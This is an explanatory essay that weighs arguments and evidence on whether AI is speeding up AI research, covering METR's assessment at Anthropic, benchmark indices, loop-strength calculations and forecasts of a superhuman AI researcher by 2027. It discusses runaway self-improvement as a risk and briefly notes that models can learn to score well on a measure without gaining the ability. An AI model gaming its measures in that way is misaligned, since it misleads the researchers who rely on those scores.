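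Better AI can loosen the financial limit by earning more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues include this wider loop in their theory but leave it out of their calculation because it works more slowly than the software loop. They cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If revenue starts at a tenth of spending, two years of such growth would bring it to nine-tenths of the original spending. Naam's five-to-ten-times estimate also covers only the software loop, so it leaves out any gains from chips bought with AI revenue.

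Data was the limit that worried Naam most in March. He argued that models need exponentially more data for linear gains and have nearly exhausted the human text on the internet. They can learn by generating their own practice material, but so far only in narrow fields such as the board game Go and coding. The coding exception is a problem for his argument because so much AI research consists of coding. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data. If so, the data shortage may never limit progress.

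In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, reviewed possible bottlenecks in data, compute and experiments. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They called their calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

### A million agents

In his October essay, Naam argues that running a million AI researchers to make up for the weakness of one would add speed more than intelligence. Parallel agents can finish many jobs sooner, but in the experiments he reviews, their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as more agents are added, and may stop altogether. Studies that predict an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains. The gap is already wide at 100 agents, and it reaches several orders of magnitude when Naam extrapolates the curves to a billion.

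Running more agents can help a great deal, but only if each has some chance of solving the problem. If each agent has an independent 1% chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 agents will succeed, and with 1,000 agents success is almost certain. But if the solution needs an idea that the model can't produce, even a billion copies will fail. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not really independent. Even when one copy finds the right answer, someone has to recognise it among the wrong ones.

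Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like, and a curve extended from small experiments to a billion agents is mostly extrapolation. According to Smith's introduction to the essay, many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's recent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That seems to count against Naam's claim, but a fairer test would compare the swarm with a few agents given the same total computing power.

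Speed and intelligence are also harder to separate than Naam suggests. Agents that only make research faster still bring the next model sooner, and the next model is more intelligent. Naam's finding rules out a company getting superintelligence simply by running more copies of the models it already has, but it is less relevant to a loop in which each generation of AI researchers is better than the last.

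### What could prove him wrong

Naam calls his calibration tentative, asks AI companies for better data, and says that his conclusion should change as the measurements do. He says breakthroughs in how AI agents divide up hard problems would weaken his case, as would signs that agents can repeatedly make conceptual advances. He also made predictions about what newly released data from Anthropic would show.

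Productivity gains are another way to test the loop's strength. With the economists' other inputs, a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 means a model ten ECI points better makes AI research about 15 to 35% more productive. At the threshold, the same improvement would make research about four times as productive. The available figures are mostly self-reported, and range from 1.4–2x in METR's survey of technical workers to about 4x in Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues say the size of these gains is hard to interpret but the upward trend is clear.

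A harder problem for Naam is that measurements of the loop in 2026 may not show how strong it will be after full automation. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each needing 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that process, the total can't fall below 50 units, so efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven abilities to produce spurts of growth that fade. But if AI later learns to improve the other process too, that limit disappears, and the change would have been hard to predict from earlier measurements.

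Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI able to do AI research could set off a runaway loop. Like Naam's, their answer depends on whether the returns to software research are above or below one, and they also consider shortages of computing power and the time needed to train new systems. Naam replies in general terms that even fully autonomous AI doesn't eliminate diminishing returns. That is true, but a loop can have diminishing returns at every step and still exceed the threshold if AI's contribution to research grows fast enough.

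The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In mathematics and competitive programming, where a computer can check answers and a model can practise thousands of times, AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Patel thinks AI research is similar enough for the same to happen there.

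Naam's data on real research are the best reason to doubt the comparison, because computers can't check the answers in much of that work. The economists describe an intermediate possibility, in which AI becomes far better at optimising algorithms but improves less at other work. The software loop could then pass the threshold while AI remained ordinary at jobs whose results take months or years to judge.

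## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If the feedback loop in AI research were strong, AI should improve faster as it does more of the research. In September 2026, Naam wrote that "we're not seeing signs of acceleration." Less than six weeks later, METR, which had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

That is a serious problem for Naam's remark, but not necessarily for his argument. AI can help researchers a great deal without making AI improve any faster, if discoveries get harder as quickly as the researchers speed up. And because a runaway requires each speedup to cause further speedups, AI can also raise the pace of progress without causing one, if the pace then settles at the new level.

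### What counts as acceleration

Naam uses two measures of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's task horizons. The research institute Epoch AI calculates the ECI with a statistical model that jointly estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same result on an easy one. In September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A tenfold gain in training efficiency adds about 15 points, so a straight line on the index represents exponential growth in efficiency, and acceleration would bend the line upwards.

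METR measures a model's task horizon by giving it software tasks that take humans different amounts of time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the stricter 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Progress on this measure is accelerating if the doubling time gets shorter.

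By that standard, AI progress had accelerated well before Naam wrote. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. But it predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable fraction of spending on compute. A company can quickly shift money into a new kind of training until most of its budget has moved, so progress can speed up for a few years without AI doing any of the research.

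Horizon estimates have also become too imprecise to settle the matter. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test contains few very long tasks, and for many of those METR has only guessed how long a person would take.

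### The comparison with AI 2027

Naam also compares progress with AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In his November essay, he calculated that the tasks AI could complete with 80% success in the scenario were 111 times as long as what OpenAI measured in its own work and 114 times as long as what Google measured.

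He made the same comparison for horizons estimated from ECI scores. When he matched the models, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, about a quarter of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps he found when he used the best model available on 1 September. Much of his most striking result therefore seems to come from comparing different models.

Naam explains the large remaining gap well. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and real research is messier. But the gap doesn't show that progress is slow. If models could always handle real tasks one-fortieth as long as benchmark tasks, both lengths would grow at the same rate. His more relevant finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, though that is only four months of data from one company.

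Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, also found that progress was slower than it predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated in February that measured progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. They calculated that at 65%, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. So AI can be well behind the scenario and still be heading for an intelligence explosion within three years.

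### Inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

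METR found that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

The headline figure makes the public result look more certain than it is. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. It also noted that AI is close to the top score on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks, and that the link between benchmark gains and wider ability is uncertain.

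Naam could not have seen most of this in September. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the scores of unreleased models rule out a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, with the same pace before and after. The scores of public models alone could fit that pattern. Even specialists had expected less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

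METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life." METR's findings support the claim that AI is speeding up progress, though people still direct the research.

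Readers can't check how METR arrived at the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to test Naam's argument about diminishing returns.

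Naam responded in his November essay, acknowledging that METR had found Anthropic's models to be accelerating AI progress. He called the redactions "irresponsible" for a company that expects AI to double its pace soon. He wants AI companies to compete in publishing such data, as OpenAI has begun to do. His case is strong because the published figures alone are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. The conclusion that progress has doubled depends heavily on trusting METR's judgement.

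Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." It requires overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. The company told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. In a separate METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)|review

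 of that August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers work

If progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, estimates by how much. AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute normally supplies 40% of progress and algorithms 60%, then doubling the total while compute grows as before requires algorithms to supply 160% of the old total, or about 2.7 times as much as they did. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

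Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the work, so two to three times as much progress takes four to nine times as much work. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

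Cotra's estimate starts from METR's doubling, so the match can't confirm it. An earlier estimate was based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From that figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

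All these figures support the claim that AI helps researchers. They also fit Naam's view of diminishing returns fairly well, since researchers who work ten times faster produce only twice the progress. Unlike Naam, Cotra expects the researchers' speed-up to keep growing quickly.

### Other companies and the public scores

Public scores rose faster in November too. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported a record ECI score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and above the earlier trend. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable's score within days. This is evidence of faster progress, but a score can't show whether AI, money or extra chips caused it.

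Google DeepMind's experience shows why the cause of AI progress matters. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

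In an interview that The News International reported on in November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. The October statement deserves more weight because it came with measurements. It is good evidence that, in at least one large laboratory, AI can help researchers without noticeably raising the pace of research.

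The economists Garicano and Imas concluded in November 2026 that AI progress had accelerated while each unit of it cost more. If they are right, Naam was wrong about the pace. But his argument predicts rising costs, and those costs suggest that some of the acceleration comes from greater spending.

### Do the gains feed themselves?

The pace can double without a runaway loop. Suppose growing staff and computing power would improve AI by 10 points a year without any help from AI. With a loop strength of 0.5, AI's own research raises the total to 20 points a year. If the outside inputs keep growing steadily, progress eventually settles at twice its old pace. In general, a loop of strength *s* multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *s*).

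The same formula gives the loop strength needed to sustain each of METR's figures. The table assumes that AI caused 80% of each speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up due to AI | Loop strength needed to sustain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (low end for Anthropic) | 1.23 times | 0.19 |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.31 times | 0.24 |
| 2 times (central estimate for Anthropic) | 1.74 times | 0.43 |
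| 3 times (high end for Anthropic) | 2.41 times | 0.58 |

Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 fits only METR's lowest figure. METR's central estimate implies a loop at least twice as strong as his upper value, and closer to the 0.6 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. This is a problem for Naam's estimate because he meant it to hold even for fully automated research, and people still do much of the work at Anthropic.

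However, the table can't rule out a runaway, because a loop stronger than 1 would also pass through a doubling. A weaker loop could produce a temporary doubling if AI suddenly became much more useful, as it may have done with Mythos. Whether the pace keeps rising over the next year or two would distinguish these cases.

The AI 2027 team expects AI to speed up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. By this estimate, AI has sped up research sooner than in the scenario, although it has lagged behind the scenario on benchmarks.

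Everyone on the team now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. One of their simplest methods extends the recent faster pace in a straight line and reaches this point by the end of 2027. That forecast depends on the faster pace continuing, but not on AI improvements speeding up further improvements.

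Lifland and colleagues have more direct evidence for a strengthening loop. They infer that each extra ECI point has recently sped up software research by a larger factor than earlier points did. If they are right, Naam's measurement could go out of date quickly. But they base this inference largely on METR's estimate, published their analysis in a hurry, and call their explanation of why their old model failed highly preliminary.

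Others who accept METR's findings are more cautious about the date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small differences in acceleration can move the date a long way. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued in March, in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), that self-improvement was real but would not lead to a fast takeoff. He still expected a year or more of rapid progress, because coding assistants were making hard engineering problems approachable.

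### Can a computer check AI research?

Dwarkesh Patel's case for runaway self-improvement depends on how similar AI research is to mathematics, where AI improved quickly because computers can check its answers. He argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research also has many results a computer can check. The clearest example is how well a model predicts text outside its training data. Others include how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

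Cindy Wu objected that choosing a good measure is most of the work. A model can learn to score well without gaining the ability the score was supposed to measure, and someone has to build the data and exercises that prevent this. Patel replied that real improvements in learning methods tend to show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also worked for general text and images.

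Wu also complained that Patel assumed AI would automate the production of data. Patel responded with an experiment, done with Princeton student Jerry Han, that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, which takes skill in machine learning but no expertise in other fields. This finding also weakens Naam's worry about running out of human text.

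Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do the job of Patel's video editor. Patel predicts that AI that is good at machine-learning research will make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models appeared about six years apart, so progress would have to be roughly three times as fast as METR now estimates it is at Anthropic.

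The comparison with mathematics is weakest on the time and computing power needed to check results. A computer can often check a formal proof in minutes, so a model can practise on thousands of them. A laboratory may have to train a large model to learn whether a new training method works in one, which takes weeks and many chips. Small trials take less time and fewer chips, but a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.
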